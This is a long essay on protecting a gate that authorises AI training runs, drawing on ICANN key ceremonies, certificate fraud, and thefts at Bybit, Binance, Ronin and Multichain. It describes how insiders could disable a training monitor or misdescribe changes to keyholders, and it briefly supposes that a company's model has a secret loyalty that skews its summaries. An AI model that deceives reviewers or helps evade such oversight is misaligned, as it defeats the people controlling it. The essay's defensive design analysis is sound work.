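The written rules did not give the officers a veto either. ICANN had designed both sites from the start to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster, but had not clearly defined "disaster". On 6 April the Policy Management Authority changed the practice statement, the formal policy for handling the key, to allow the new plan. On 16 April the board authorised the chief executive to carry it out. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record that every director present voted in favour, after questions about what outside experts had said and how the officers would take part. By then the officers had begun sending their keys. The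 equivalent for a training gate would be a management that has physical access to the key shares and can rewrite the rule that keeps it from using them.

ICANN used this power cautiously. Before the board voted, staff consulted the officers, the auditor, Verisign, several committees and two mailing lists, and notified another list of about 700 people. They published the plan and let anyone watch. ICANN took this care because, as Davies explained in his slides, DNSSEC provides security only if people are confident that nobody has compromised the key. If ICANN had used the key in secret and been found out, it would have damaged that confidence.

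How much the objections changed is less clear. ICANN did avoid drilling the boxes, as Myasoedov had asked, but The Register attributes the decision to the trouble that the February drilling had caused. The staff and the officers also both wanted valid signatures before July. The episode therefore shows how a well-meaning operator behaves when its keyholders are absent, but gives little evidence about how an operator behaves when its keyholders refuse.

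### The root key change of October 2026

ICANN would respond to detected misuse by replacing the root key, which takes a lot of work. It had planned to change the key every three years after the first change in 2018, but the pandemic delayed the second change. IANA generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because its HSMs were reaching the end of their life. It generated the current replacement, KSK-2024, in April 2024.

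The new key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Many resolvers automatically start trusting a new key 30 days after they first see it signed by the old key. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the new key.

ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, two and a half years after generating it. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the old key's deletion for 29 April and the creation of the next key for 30 April.

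An emergency replacement would have to be faster, and IANA has a separate plan for one. But no replacement works until the operators of DNS resolvers accept the new key, and ICANN does not control them. They are thousands of independent organisations, and any of them could stop trusting ICANN's key if it learned that ICANN had misused it.

### Would an AI company face the same restraints?

Each of these restraints is weaker at an AI company, which also owns the system that controls which jobs run. A chief executive who obtained enough keys to launch a forbidden job could run it on the company's cluster without the cooperation of any outside operator.

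Publicity is the hardest feature of the ceremonies for an AI company to reproduce. ICANN can show everything except the private key, because the root zone is public anyway. A company will not stream discussions of its training data and reward rules, because competitors could watch. It could publish less, such as the hash of each launch authorisation and the names of its signers. Outsiders would then learn that a run had started and whether the usual people had approved it, but not the run's purpose. This would expose an executive who used the gate with too few independent signers, but not one who bypassed it by training on other machines.

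ICANN had time to consult because it makes its signatures a quarter ahead. Davies's first message came about three months before the July deadline, and nobody was racing ICANN to sign the root. A company that believes a competitor is two weeks behind may see two weeks of consultation as the control's whole drawback. It could have keyholders renew standing policies well before they expire, so that a disagreement does not immediately stop the cluster, but new runs would still have their own deadlines.

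A root key is useless to ICANN if people distrust it, but a model trained without its monitor may work just as well for customers, or better. The chief executive's reputation would suffer only if someone found out and cared. Staff might leak that the monitor was disabled, and an auditor might resign over it, but the company can have both sign confidentiality agreements.

A company can compensate for some of this by giving its outside keyholders more control than ICANN gives its crypto officers. They should keep their signing devices at home or in their own offices, instead of holding keys to boxes in the company's building, which a locksmith could drill open. Too many devices might then be lost or out of reach at once. ICANN has good reason to fear that, because a missed ceremony could break the internet for millions of people, but a late training run would do far less harm.

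## DigiNotar, Bybit and Binance: valid signatures obtained by intruders

ICANN's crypto officers can watch what the root key signs while their cards are in the machine, but most keyholders see much less. At DigiNotar, Bybit and Binance, intruders got valid signatures without stealing any keys, as far as investigators have found. The signing systems worked normally and approved what the intruders wanted.

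### DigiNotar's false certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. Browsers accept a certificate for any website from any authority they trust, so web users worldwide depended on DigiNotar's keys. Before its servers signed a certificate, staff were supposed to check that the applicant controlled the website. The company kept its signing keys in HSMs.

In July 2011 an intruder who controlled DigiNotar's servers had them sign certificates for Google and many other sites. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531 false certificates in its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012). There may have been more, because the intruder had administrator rights on all eight servers that issued certificates and could have altered the logs, which were stored on the same servers.

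The HSMs kept the keys from being copied, but they did not check whether anyone had vetted an applicant. An employee had to activate each key with a smartcard, and the HSM then used it to sign whatever the server sent. The servers were publishing lists of cancelled certificates automatically, so Fox-IT inferred that staff had left some keys active. Entrust's operator cards carry the same risk if their holders unlock a key and leave it loaded.

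DigiNotar checked certificates against approved applications only after the HSM had signed them. On 19 July a routine check found certificates that matched no application, and the company revoked them, but it missed one for Google. It did not tell browser makers or the public about the intrusion.

For most of August, someone used that certificate to intercept traffic to Google, including email. Browsers often check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid, and Fox-IT found such checks on this one from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The interception became known when a user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why the Chrome browser was showing a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities Google used for its own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browsers without such a list accepted the certificate. Within days the main browser makers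 stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

### How Certificate Transparency makes certificates visible

Google could protect its own sites with a list inside its own browser, but a bank or a newspaper could not. *Certificate Transparency* (2013), by the Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, proposed a more general remedy, which puts certificates in public logs where website owners can look for ones they never ordered.

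1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version to several logs, which independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits its operator to publishing the entry within a set time, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks enough receipts. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018.
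5. Website owners, or services that they pay, search the logs for their own names.

The browser then rejects any false certificate that an intruder at a certificate authority leaves out of the logs, and the domain's real owner can see any that he logs.

This only works if a log's operator cannot quietly delete an entry. To prevent that, the operator's software arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. With eight certificates, it hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. The operator signs the last hash, called the root, which depends on all eight certificates. To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three other hashes: that of certificate 4, the combined hash of 1 and 2, and the combined hash of 5 to 8. Anyone can combine these with certificate 3 and check that the result matches the signed root. The proof grows by one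 hash each time the log doubles, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries. An operator could still show one version of the log to the victim and another to everyone else, so people who monitor logs need to compare the roots they receive.

The logs have caught errors. In September 2015 Google used them to find a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without Google's knowledge. Symantec said it had been testing. But a log helps only if someone reads it. Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1, reported in September 2025 that a Croatian authority had issued twelve certificates for that address without permission, starting in February 2024. They were in the public logs the whole time. Cloudflare runs a monitoring service for such certificates,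 but admitted that its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, and that it had not turned on alerts for all its own domain names because there were too many to read.

### Bybit's three signers

DigiNotar's servers signed without human review, but Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required people to approve each transaction from the wallet that held much of its customers' ether. The wallet used multisignature, in which three signers each had a key on a separate hardware device and a program on the Ethereum blockchain released money only when all three had signed.

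On 21 February 2025, Bybit's signers received a request to approve what looked like a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The web page describing it came from Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and showed the expected address and amount. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. Zhou said his finance chief called about half an hour later to tell him that the ether was gone. The thieves took around 401,000 ether, worth about $1.5 billion.

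Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, found that someone had altered the page on Safe's side so that it misdescribed this one wallet's transactions. Sygnia found no sign of an intrusion into Bybit's own systems. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit.

The three people had actually signed an instruction for the wallet to run another program's code, not a payment. NCC Group's *in depth technical analysis of the bybit hack* reproduces the format of a request to Safe's system, which includes a field called "operation" alongside details such as the recipient and amount. In an ordinary payment that field is 0. A value of 1 makes the wallet run the other program's code with the wallet's own authority. In Bybit's case, that code replaced the program that counted signatures. The thieves could then empty the wallet without anyone else's approval, much as the chief executive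 could act alone after the imaginary firmware update that cut the list of keyholders to her name.

Each signer's device had a small screen that Safe's web page could not alter, but it showed the transaction as raw data and hashes, which few people can interpret. Zhou said afterwards that he had not checked it fully, and no one had independently worked out what the transaction would do. The wallet also required only the same three signatures to replace its own program as to make a payment, and imposed no delay on either.

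Attackers had used a similar trick in October 2024 against Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender. Three of its developers approved malicious transactions on hardware devices while their computers displayed harmless ones, and the company lost about $50 million.

### Binance's automated signatures

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, made too many payments for people to approve each one. One of its Ethereum wallets had sent 18.9 million transactions (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). It was a hot wallet, connected to the internet so that software could pay customers at once. The withdrawal process was supposed to check each payment before an internal signing service signed it.

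On 29 October 2026 an intruder took about $6.3 billion from these wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, said that the attacker had apparently used an engineer's compromised laptop to access an internal service and submit unauthorised withdrawals, and that Binance had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance later traced the intrusion back to June, said that the attackers had used its internal AI tools, and confirmed that the transfers had bypassed the usual withdrawal process. It seems, then, that the signing service signed the requests it received, as DigiNotar's HSMs had, without itself confirming that they had passed through that process.

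The analysis firm TRM Labs said most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026). The FBI again blamed TraderTraitor.

The largest single loss resembles Bybit's. Since 2025 an Ethereum wallet has been able to sign a short authorisation that puts it under the control of a program, which is useful for bundling payments. Donnelly reports that Binance's systems signed such an authorisation in favour of the intruder's program. The intruder then moved about $2.5 billion in 64 assets in one transaction, with no further signature from Binance. A separate Binance account had a rule that only this wallet could move its money, so the intruder could take about $820 million more from that account without breaking the rule.

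Binance suspended withdrawals, but transfers continued because they did not go through the withdrawal system and the authorisation was still in force. Donnelly says that Binance's own routine operations kept paying money into the captured wallet. To end the intruder's control, the wallet had to sign a cancellation of the authorisation, and even a new key would not have been enough.

FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of an account by the outside security firm Blockaid, says that Blockaid's alarm went off less than two minutes after the $2.5 billion left. Within 11 minutes, its software had classified the theft as the work of someone with a copy of the private key. If Binance is right, that was an understandable mistake, because a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as one that an intruder gets the rightful signing system to make.

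Quick detection helped recover part of the money. Some digital coins have an issuer who can freeze them, and by early November issuers and others had frozen or blocked about $2.85 billion. The thieves tried to avoid these freezes. *Binance's $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes one trade in which they gave up $325 million in freezable coins for about $285 million in ether, which nobody can freeze. Binance said it would cover the losses itself. It plans to have independent experts review the incident but has given no date.

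### Possessing a key and understanding what it signs

Splitting a key makes it harder for one person to hold enough of it to sign, but does not help the holders understand what they are signing. Bybit had divided possession well among three people, each with their own key and device, but all three learned what they were approving from the same web page.

Suppose that each of three signers, checking separately, would notice a false description half the time. The chance that all three miss it is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If they all rely on one false page and check nothing else, all three miss it every time. Signing in turn can make them less likely to notice, since the last signer may take the earlier signatures as evidence that somebody has checked. If one of the three signers is behind the deception, only two are left to notice it, and the chance that both miss it is one in four even if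 they check separately.

Suppose an independent director at an AI company is at home when her phone shows a request to approve a training run. The request contains a description, "fix for false alarms, otherwise unchanged", and a 64-character hash. She knows that the hash identifies the launch authorisation, the file that specifies the run's code, data, grading and limits. She has her signing device with her, and nobody is pressuring her. If she signs, the gate will receive a valid signature.

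She cannot tell from the hash alone whether the monitor is in the file. She would need to know that her device is signing the hash shown on her phone, that the hash belongs to the file somebody reviewed, and that the file does what its description says.

Bybit's thieves had to break into a supplier to control what the signers saw. A chief executive probably wouldn't need to, because her staff write the description, maintain the approval page and decide which documents to attach. They may believe the description themselves, if the engineer who prepared the file misled them too. She runs a risk that a foreign thief does not, because the signed file remains as evidence. An auditor who later compares it with the description can find out who lied, but the training run may have finished by then.

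### Checking a request before approving it

The simplest protection is a display that the company's IT department does not control. The director's signing device could receive the whole authorisation, compute the hash itself and show the main entries in words on its own screen, including the monitor, the number of chip-hours and the starting checkpoint, so that a false web page could not alter what she reads. The device must be able to parse the file's format to do this. Bybit's signers had independent screens, but the screens showed data that the signers could not read. Whoever writes the device's software can also mislead every director who uses it, so the company should not be the only supplier of updates.

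People may also take shortcuts when the screen is small. If the device shows only a hash, the director may compare just the first four and last four of its 64 characters with those on her phone. Each character has 16 possible values, so an attacker would need about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts to find a different file that matches in those eight places. A single graphics card can do that in seconds. Matching all 64 characters is infeasible, so software should do the comparison, or the director should scan the complete hash with the device's camera.

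The outside auditor could also fetch the code, data manifest and settings, build the authorisation on her own computer and read its hash to the director over the telephone. If it differs from the hash on the director's device, neither of them signs. This would expose a false approval page, because the altered file would produce a different hash. The company would have to define the file's format exactly, since an extra space or a different order of entries would change the hash and cause a false alarm. After a few false alarms, people might start ignoring mismatches.

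The second derivation is only as independent as its inputs. If an insider has altered the company's repository and the auditor downloads everything from it, she will compute the same hash as everyone else, but for the wrong program. Matching hashes show only that the two women have the same file, so someone still has to read it.

Few directors could read a complete training configuration, but many could read what has changed since the last one they approved. For the Friday request, the device might show this:

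| Entry | Last approved run | Proposed run |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Halts the job after an alarm | Records the alarm and continues |
| Grading instructions | Hash beginning 51d0 | Hash beginning e8a2 |
| All other entries | | No change |

The director can understand the top row without technical training. The change was described as a fix for false alarms, but she can see that the monitor will no longer stop anything. She might still decide that this is reasonable for a week, but she would know what she was accepting.

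The grading instructions are harder to check. She can see only that they have changed, so she needs the same kind of comparison for the underlying file, and perhaps for files beneath that. Changing one word there may matter more than adding 40,000 lines of code elsewhere, which may be an ordinary week's output when AI agents write most of the code. The comparison must also start from the last version that a quorum approved. If the company's staff can choose the starting point, they can pick a version in which the monitor is already weakened, and the table will show no change.

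A language model could summarise long changes for the director. If the company's own model writes the summary, however, the people who want the change may also control the model's instructions, and the summary would be unreliable if the model had a secret loyalty. An auditor could run a fixed copy of a different developer's model on her own machines, which would keep the code confidential. That model would still make mistakes, and a skilled engineer could write code designed to get past it. The director should use such a summary as a guide to which lines to ask about.

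All these checks take time, so they suit a few important approvals a month. They would do little to protect jobs that a machine approves thousands of times a day under a standing policy.

### Limiting what a key can sign

When approvals are automated, a company can restrict what the key can sign. Binance's hot wallets existed to make payments, so their keys probably didn't need to be able to sign away control of a whole wallet. A signing service could refuse every type of message except payments, check independently that each payment matches an approved withdrawal, and stop signing when payments reach a fixed hourly total. With a limit of $50 million an hour, a wallet that lost $2.5 billion in one transaction would have lost at most $50 million before the next hour began. But an exchange may have legitimate reasons to exceed the limit, such as when frightened customers all withdraw at once,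 and someone then needs the power to raise it.

A certificate can similarly restrict a certificate authority to particular names, such as those ending in .nl. That restriction would have made DigiNotar's Google certificate useless, but it would also have stopped DigiNotar from serving Dutch customers with .com addresses.

At an AI company, the key that automatically approves small jobs should have no power over large jobs, the policy, the gate or the list of keyholders. Bybit's signers approved a transaction containing code that rewrote the approval rule. A training job also contains code, and if the machines that run it can write to the gate's settings, an approved job can remove the gate without meeting the rules for changing it openly. Training machines should therefore have no permission to alter the gate.

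These limits have to run where neither the intruder nor the chief executive's staff can edit them. If the signing service enforces them in ordinary software, the engineers who maintain the service can delete them. An HSM could enforce some of them internally, but anyone who wanted to change those limits could then try to persuade the holders of its administrator cards. The limits also have to cover the right actions, because a cap on chip-hours would not detect that a small job had switched off the monitor.

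A delay is a useful limit on rare and powerful actions. If Bybit's wallet had waited 24 hours before accepting a new program, the company could have discovered the deception and cancelled the change. The waiting period suggested earlier for changes of keyholders could apply to policy changes too. It would cause little trouble unless a change was urgent, though people can easily claim urgency when there is none.

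### Logging approvals before they take effect

Binance's losses were visible on public blockchains as they happened, and Blockaid raised an alarm in less than two minutes. By then the largest wallet was nearly empty. A public record of a completed action mostly helps people recover losses and assign blame. An AI company could recover even less, because nobody can freeze a model that its staff have already trained and copied.

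The company could follow Certificate Transparency, where a certificate must be logged before it works. The gate would start a large run only after receiving receipts from two outside logs and then waiting, say, 48 hours. The log entry would need only the hash of the authorisation, the signers' names and the time. Each keyholder would receive an alert about any approval made in her name, so a head of safety whose account an administrator had misused would find out before the run began. A director who had signed one file believing it was another would also find out in time, provided that the auditor checked the logged hash against the file she meant to approve.

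Website owners know which certificates they ordered, so they can easily recognise a false one. For a log of training runs, only the keyholders and the auditor would know what to expect, and outsiders would see only random-looking characters. If the alerts do not cover an entry, as happened at Cloudflare, or the keyholders stop reading the alerts, the log will record the misuse without anyone noticing. The company should therefore keep the number of entries small and pay someone outside management to check each one, with the right to stop the run while an entry is in doubt.

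## Ronin and Multichain: several keys under one controller

Bybit's thieves had to deceive three people because three separate people held the keys. At two other cryptocurrency services, Ronin and Multichain, one party could use far more of the keys than it was supposed to. Both services were bridges, which move money between blockchains. A bridge locks up the coins a customer deposits on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. When someone returns the tokens, a quorum of keyholders approves the release of the coins.

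### How Sky Mavis came to have five signatures

Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity, ran the Ronin bridge, which let players move money in and out of the game. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and any five could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, so it seemed to need at least one outside validator to reach five.

In November 2021 the game had so much traffic that Sky Mavis asked for help from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that was associated with the game and ran one of the other validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf so that players could transact for free. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone in control of Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain five signatures.

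On 23 March 2022 attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, from Ronin in two withdrawals. Ronin's postmortem, *Back to Building*, says that they compromised one employee with a targeted fraudulent message and got from there to the four validators. They then used the server that handled free transactions to get the DAO's signature. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* puts the loss at $614 million. Sky Mavis did not properly monitor large withdrawals and found out six days later, when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group.

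There is no sign that Sky Mavis's leaders misused the fifth signature, but the scheme would not have stopped them. A party that controls *m* of the keys needs only *k* − *m* signatures from others to meet a *k*-of-*n* rule. Sky Mavis needed one outside signature (5 − 4) before November 2021 and none afterwards.

A temporary permission is easy to forget because nothing breaks when people leave it in place, so it should have an expiry date and lapse unless someone renews it. Suppose an AI company's outside auditor goes on holiday during a busy month and lets the head of security's office use her signing service. She should grant this for one named purpose and a fixed number of days, and her own system should enforce the limit. The gate cannot enforce it because it receives only a genuine signature from the auditor's key, as the Ronin bridge did from the DAO's. Someone therefore has to inspect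 each keyholder's own equipment for such permissions.

### What Ronin changed

Ronin immediately raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the blockchain or got stuck. With eight of nine signatures required, an intruder with the same five would have needed three more, but any two faulty validators could stop all withdrawals.

Sky Mavis blamed the theft on having too few validators. It soon had 11, aimed for 21 within three months and hoped eventually to have more than 100. The number of validators seems to be only part of the problem. If Sky Mavis had run ten of 21 validators and been able to sign for an eleventh, a majority rule would have failed in the same way. New validators help if other people run them, and Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* reports that Sky Mavis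 planned to divide the 21 among various stakeholders.

When the bridge reopened in June 2022, Ronin had tied the threshold to the amount:

| Withdrawal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 70% of validator signatures |
| $1 million to $10 million | 90% of validator signatures |
| $10 million or more | 90% of validator signatures, human review and a seven-day review period |

It also set a daily limit of $50 million, which an administrator could reset, and created a group of "governors" who could vote to change the thresholds, the validators or the bridge's code.

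In August 2024 an upgrade removed the Ronin bridge's signing threshold, apparently by accident. According to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024), the upgrade had gone through the governance process but made the bridge misread the number of votes it needed. Three Sigma's *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge* explains that the new code left the minimum at zero, so any signature was enough. Outsiders took about $12 million and returned it. After every update to a training gate, someone should submit a harmless job with one signature too few and confirm that the gate refuses it.

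### Multichain's 21 nodes

Multichain, a bridge that connected more than 80 blockchains, used threshold signatures. It split its key among 21 computers, or nodes, and at least 11 had to take part in signing. Multichain said that various organisations, institutions and individuals ran the nodes. *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment*, an outside review by Lavi_54 and dabar_90 from before the collapse, noted that many of these operators were members of Multichain's own team.

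The reviewers also described a warning sign that was publicly visible on the blockchain. Critics had noticed that the nodes were moving customers' locked coins elsewhere without asking. Multichain replied that it was distributing the funds efficiently and that they were safe. The reviewers took the episode as evidence that the nodes were "tightly coordinated" and could control users' money. If the transfers had needed approval from each of 11 unrelated organisations, one of them would probably have objected. The reviewers nevertheless reported no severe risks for Curve, the exchange whose use of Multichain they were assessing.

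On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took away Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. According to a team statement reposted by Binance, the team then contacted the node operators and found that they had lost access to their servers. All the node servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in. The police also had his computers, phones and hardware wallets. He had controlled the company's operating funds as well.

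The bridge kept running for a while with no one in charge, but some transfers got stuck and the team could not repair the faults. In June, Zhaojun's family logged in from his home computer and let engineers use it for a few repairs. On 7 July someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. Two days later Zhaojun's sister transferred the remaining assets in one pool to her own addresses, which the team described as an attempt to preserve them. The police detained her on 13 July, and the team shut the service down.

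Nobody has established publicly who took the money on 7 July. The sister told the team that she had found a login from Kunming, China. The analysis firm Chainalysis thought the theft could be an inside job, according to Blockworks' *Multichain’s $130M exploit potentially an inside job*. Michael Kong, who ran the Fantom Foundation, a customer of Multichain, at first suspected a shakedown by local police but later could not rule out the involvement of someone connected with the company (DL News' *Singapore court ruling fans suspicions*).

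Fantom sued in Singapore, arguing that Multichain had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". Fantom won about $2.2 million, but Multichain never appeared in court. The judge stressed that his account of the facts came mainly from Fantom's assertions and that he was making no finding on their merits (Faizal, 2024, *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*). The court later put Multichain into liquidation. In October 2025 the liquidators were still trying to recover $63 million in frozen USDC (The Block, 2025, *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators*).

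The account of Zhaojun's control rests mostly on the word of his own team, who had an obvious reason to blame him in his absence. But in doing so they also admitted that the service lacked the independence it had advertised, which they had little to gain by inventing.

Multichain may have split its key correctly. Distributed key generation can ensure that no node ever sees the whole key, but this gives little protection if one person can log in to every node. The owner of a cloud account can usually copy its servers' disks, and so might collect all the shares. Customers could not have detected this from the signatures, because a threshold signature looks the same whoever produced it.

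An AI company could end up in the same position by accident. Suppose its IT department gives the five keyholders an approval app and, for convenience, stores their signing keys on servers in the company's cloud account. Each keyholder has a separate login and approves jobs on her own phone. The director and the auditor may believe nothing can happen without them, but the head of infrastructure, who reports to the chief executive, can use all five keys.

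### Testing whether keyholders are independent

An outsider learns little from the number of keys unless she also knows who could control each one. Ripple's documentation for its custody product describes four nodes, any three of which can sign. Ripple and the customer run two each. Two parties therefore control all four shares, and either can block a signature.

Independence has several parts, and two keyholders can be separate in one respect but not in another. An outside auditor could check a training gate as follows:

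| What keyholders may share | What one person could do with it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Dismiss several keyholders for refusing to sign | Read the contracts, cross out everyone the same person can dismiss, and see whether a quorum still needs anyone else |
| Pay | Threaten several keyholders' income | Ask how much of each keyholder's income and wealth comes from the company, including shares and consulting fees |
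| Building | Get at several signing devices | Ask keyholders, without warning, to show their devices on a video call from outside the company's premises |
| Cloud account | Copy or shut down several keys | See the bill and the owner's name for every signing server, then disconnect the company's account for an hour and find out who can still sign |
| Software supplier | Change what several keyholders see or approve | Ask who can issue an update, and whether any keyholder checks requests with a different program |
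| HSM vendor | Exploit one flaw, or one vendor's firmware key, to reach several devices | List each device's make and firmware, and see whether a single make could form a quorum |
| Administrator | Reset logins or issue new cards | Ask the IT staff to try to sign a harmless test job as one of the keyholders |
| Power of appointment | Fill several positions with allies | Ask who chose each keyholder and who would choose the successor |

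Five keyholders will have to share some things. Under a 3-of-5 rule, some can use the same make of HSM, as long as no make holds more than two of the keys. A flaw in one make then exposes at most two keys, which is too few to sign, and if the company has to withdraw those devices, at least three keyholders can still sign.

The auditor also has to combine the rows, by listing every key that each powerful person could use by any route and comparing the list with the signing rule. Suppose the company has a 4-of-5 rule. The chief executive has her own key and can dismiss the heads of safety and security, which gives her three. Her IT staff administer the laptop on which the independent director signs, which gives her a fourth. An auditor who applied the employment test and the administrator test separately would not find all four. Sky Mavis likewise had four signatures because it owned the validators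 and a fifth because of a permission.

Some of this information can be public. NEAR One's *NEAR MPC*, a page about a network that splits signing keys, links to a live list of the operators and shows how many run their nodes in verified secure hardware. A similar page for a training gate would let outsiders ask better questions, although a list of names would not show who pays the operators.

### Fifteen signers and one program

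The software supplier is probably the easiest shared dependency to miss, because the keyholders can be independent of one another. Liquid, a bitcoin transfer network created by the company Blockstream, requires signatures from 11 of its 15 signers to release bitcoin. On 6 September 2026, someone used a bug in Elements, the network's software, to create about 4,000 unbacked tokens and exchanged them for real bitcoin worth about $320 million.

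TRM Labs found that the payout came 36 minutes after the tokens were created. The signers' systems approved the withdrawal because Elements treated the tokens as valid. Blockstream said nobody had compromised its signing keys. The person responsible later returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept nearly 600, according to The Block's *Liquid Network attacker returns 3,400 BTC after bug fix* (2026).

Eleven signatures therefore gave about as much protection as one, because the same error in one program affected all of them. Critics complained that an update from one supplier could undo the arrangement. Gizmodo quotes one critic who conceded that everyone has to install updates for themselves but said that nobody had checked the code.

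Splitting the key with software from a second supplier may not help if both suppliers use the same method. Makriyannis (2023), of the custody firm Fireblocks, reported four new attacks on threshold signing that affected 16 vendors or software libraries. Most of the attacks did not depend on one supplier's programming errors.

At a training gate, the outside auditor could check launch authorisations with a separately written program. The authorisation file has only a handful of entries, so a second program would take little work to write. The two programs would sometimes disagree about a harmless detail and delay a run, which seems acceptable if the company starts only a few large runs a month.

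### Why cryptography cannot detect a copied share

An honest audit can find shared employers and cloud accounts, but it may miss a private agreement. In the earlier example of a key split with Shamir's method, keyholder 2 could read her share, the number 6, to the chief executive over the phone. Her share would still work, the public key would not change, and nothing at the gate would look different.

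Someone who holds a key share could prove mathematically that she knows it, but not that nobody else does. The documentation for SUNFISH's *Secure Multiparty Computation (SMC)*, a system in which three servers compute on divided data, says that independent parties who do not collude must host the servers. It suggests government bodies from different jurisdictions, or organisations that want a correct result.

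Replacing the shares regularly makes a copied share useless, but it doesn't stop a keyholder from giving someone else continuing use of her share. If keyholder 2 sets her device to automatically sign requests from the chief executive's server, it will keep signing them even if she refreshes her share every night. Keeping the share in an HSM prevents her from copying it, but she can still lend the HSM or connect it to someone else's computer.

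### Making betrayal traceable or costly

Cryptographers have tried to make collusion riskier instead. In 2021, Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing. They considered keyholders who hide their shares inside a program and sell it. The buyer enters the missing shares, and the program returns the secret. An investigator who obtains the program should be able to prove whose shares are in it.

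The small example shows how this could work. Suppose the program contains two of the five shares. The investigator enters keyholder 3's true share, 3, and gets the secret, 7. She then enters 4 instead. If the hidden shares belong to keyholders 1 and 2, the answer rises by 1, because keyholder 3's Lagrange weight in that group is 1. If they belong to keyholders 1 and 4, the weight is −2 and the answer falls by 2. Each of the six possible pairs changes the answer by a different amount, so comparing the two answers identifies the sellers.

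In 2024, Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem published a practical version for Shamir's method, with shares only twice as large as the secret. It works only if somebody obtains the program and fewer than k keyholders contributed to it. Any k keyholders can instead rebuild the key and sell it, and the key does not identify them.

Also in 2024, Stefan Dziembowski, Sebastian Faust and colleagues proposed secret sharing with snitching, which is meant to deal with larger conspiracies. Rebuilding the secret without permission produces evidence of the collusion, which a conspirator can use to have the others punished, for example by taking a deposit they have paid. Conspirators could try to avoid this by rebuilding the secret through a joint computation in which nobody sees the evidence. The scheme therefore relies on work that is easy for one machine but impractically slow for several machines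 that don't trust one another to do jointly. One conspirator's machine has to do this work, which gives its owner the evidence.

This could deter strangers who fear betrayal. It would do less at a company where the conspirators all work for the chief executive and she controls the machine, since she has no reason to report herself. Both schemes also deal with a secret that people reassemble, such as a key that decrypts stored weights, so they would need adapting for a signing key that nobody ever assembles.

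A third line of research deals with keyholders who do not fully control their keys. The head of safety might sign normally every day while her key sits in secure hardware programmed to accept the chief executive's commands as well, or to block certain requests. In 2024, Mahimna Kelkar, Kushal Babel and colleagues proposed a test called a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that a person can use her key without restriction. One version assumes that secure hardware is sound. The other uses the fast chips built for bitcoin mining and assumes that neither secure hardware nor a joint computation could do the required calculations with a hidden key as quickly.

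The proof would show that the head of safety is free to use her key as she likes, but she would also be free to give the chief executive a copy. The proof also conflicts with ordinary HSM practice, because a key that cannot leave its module is restricted by design. A company that wants to prevent copying would keep the keys in HSMs and go without the proof. Its auditor would then have to check who can send requests to each module.

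## Lavabit, Apple and kidnapped keyholders: coercion by courts, governments and criminals

An honest keyholder with her own device, software and income can still be forced to sign. Someone may coerce her alone, coerce enough keyholders to make a quorum, or leave the keyholders in peace and coerce the organisation that runs the gate. Criminals do this with violence, while courts and governments can do it lawfully. (Employers and colleagues can apply pressure too, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023.)

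### Lavabit's owner and the daily fine

Lavabit was a small American email service with more than 400,000 users. Ladar Levison owned it, ran it and controlled its keys. In June 2013 the FBI wanted to record when and with whom one customer exchanged messages, but not what the messages said. Lavabit encrypted its traffic with five key pairs that served all its customers, so anyone with the private keys could read everyone's traffic. The appeals court's opinion, Agee's *In Re* (2014), gives the sequence:

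| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 June | A magistrate judge ordered Lavabit to let the FBI install a recording device. Levison refused, and a second order that day warned him of penalties for contempt of court. |
| 13 July | Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or sooner if his schedule allowed. The government wanted it immediately and had no way to check it, so it declined. |
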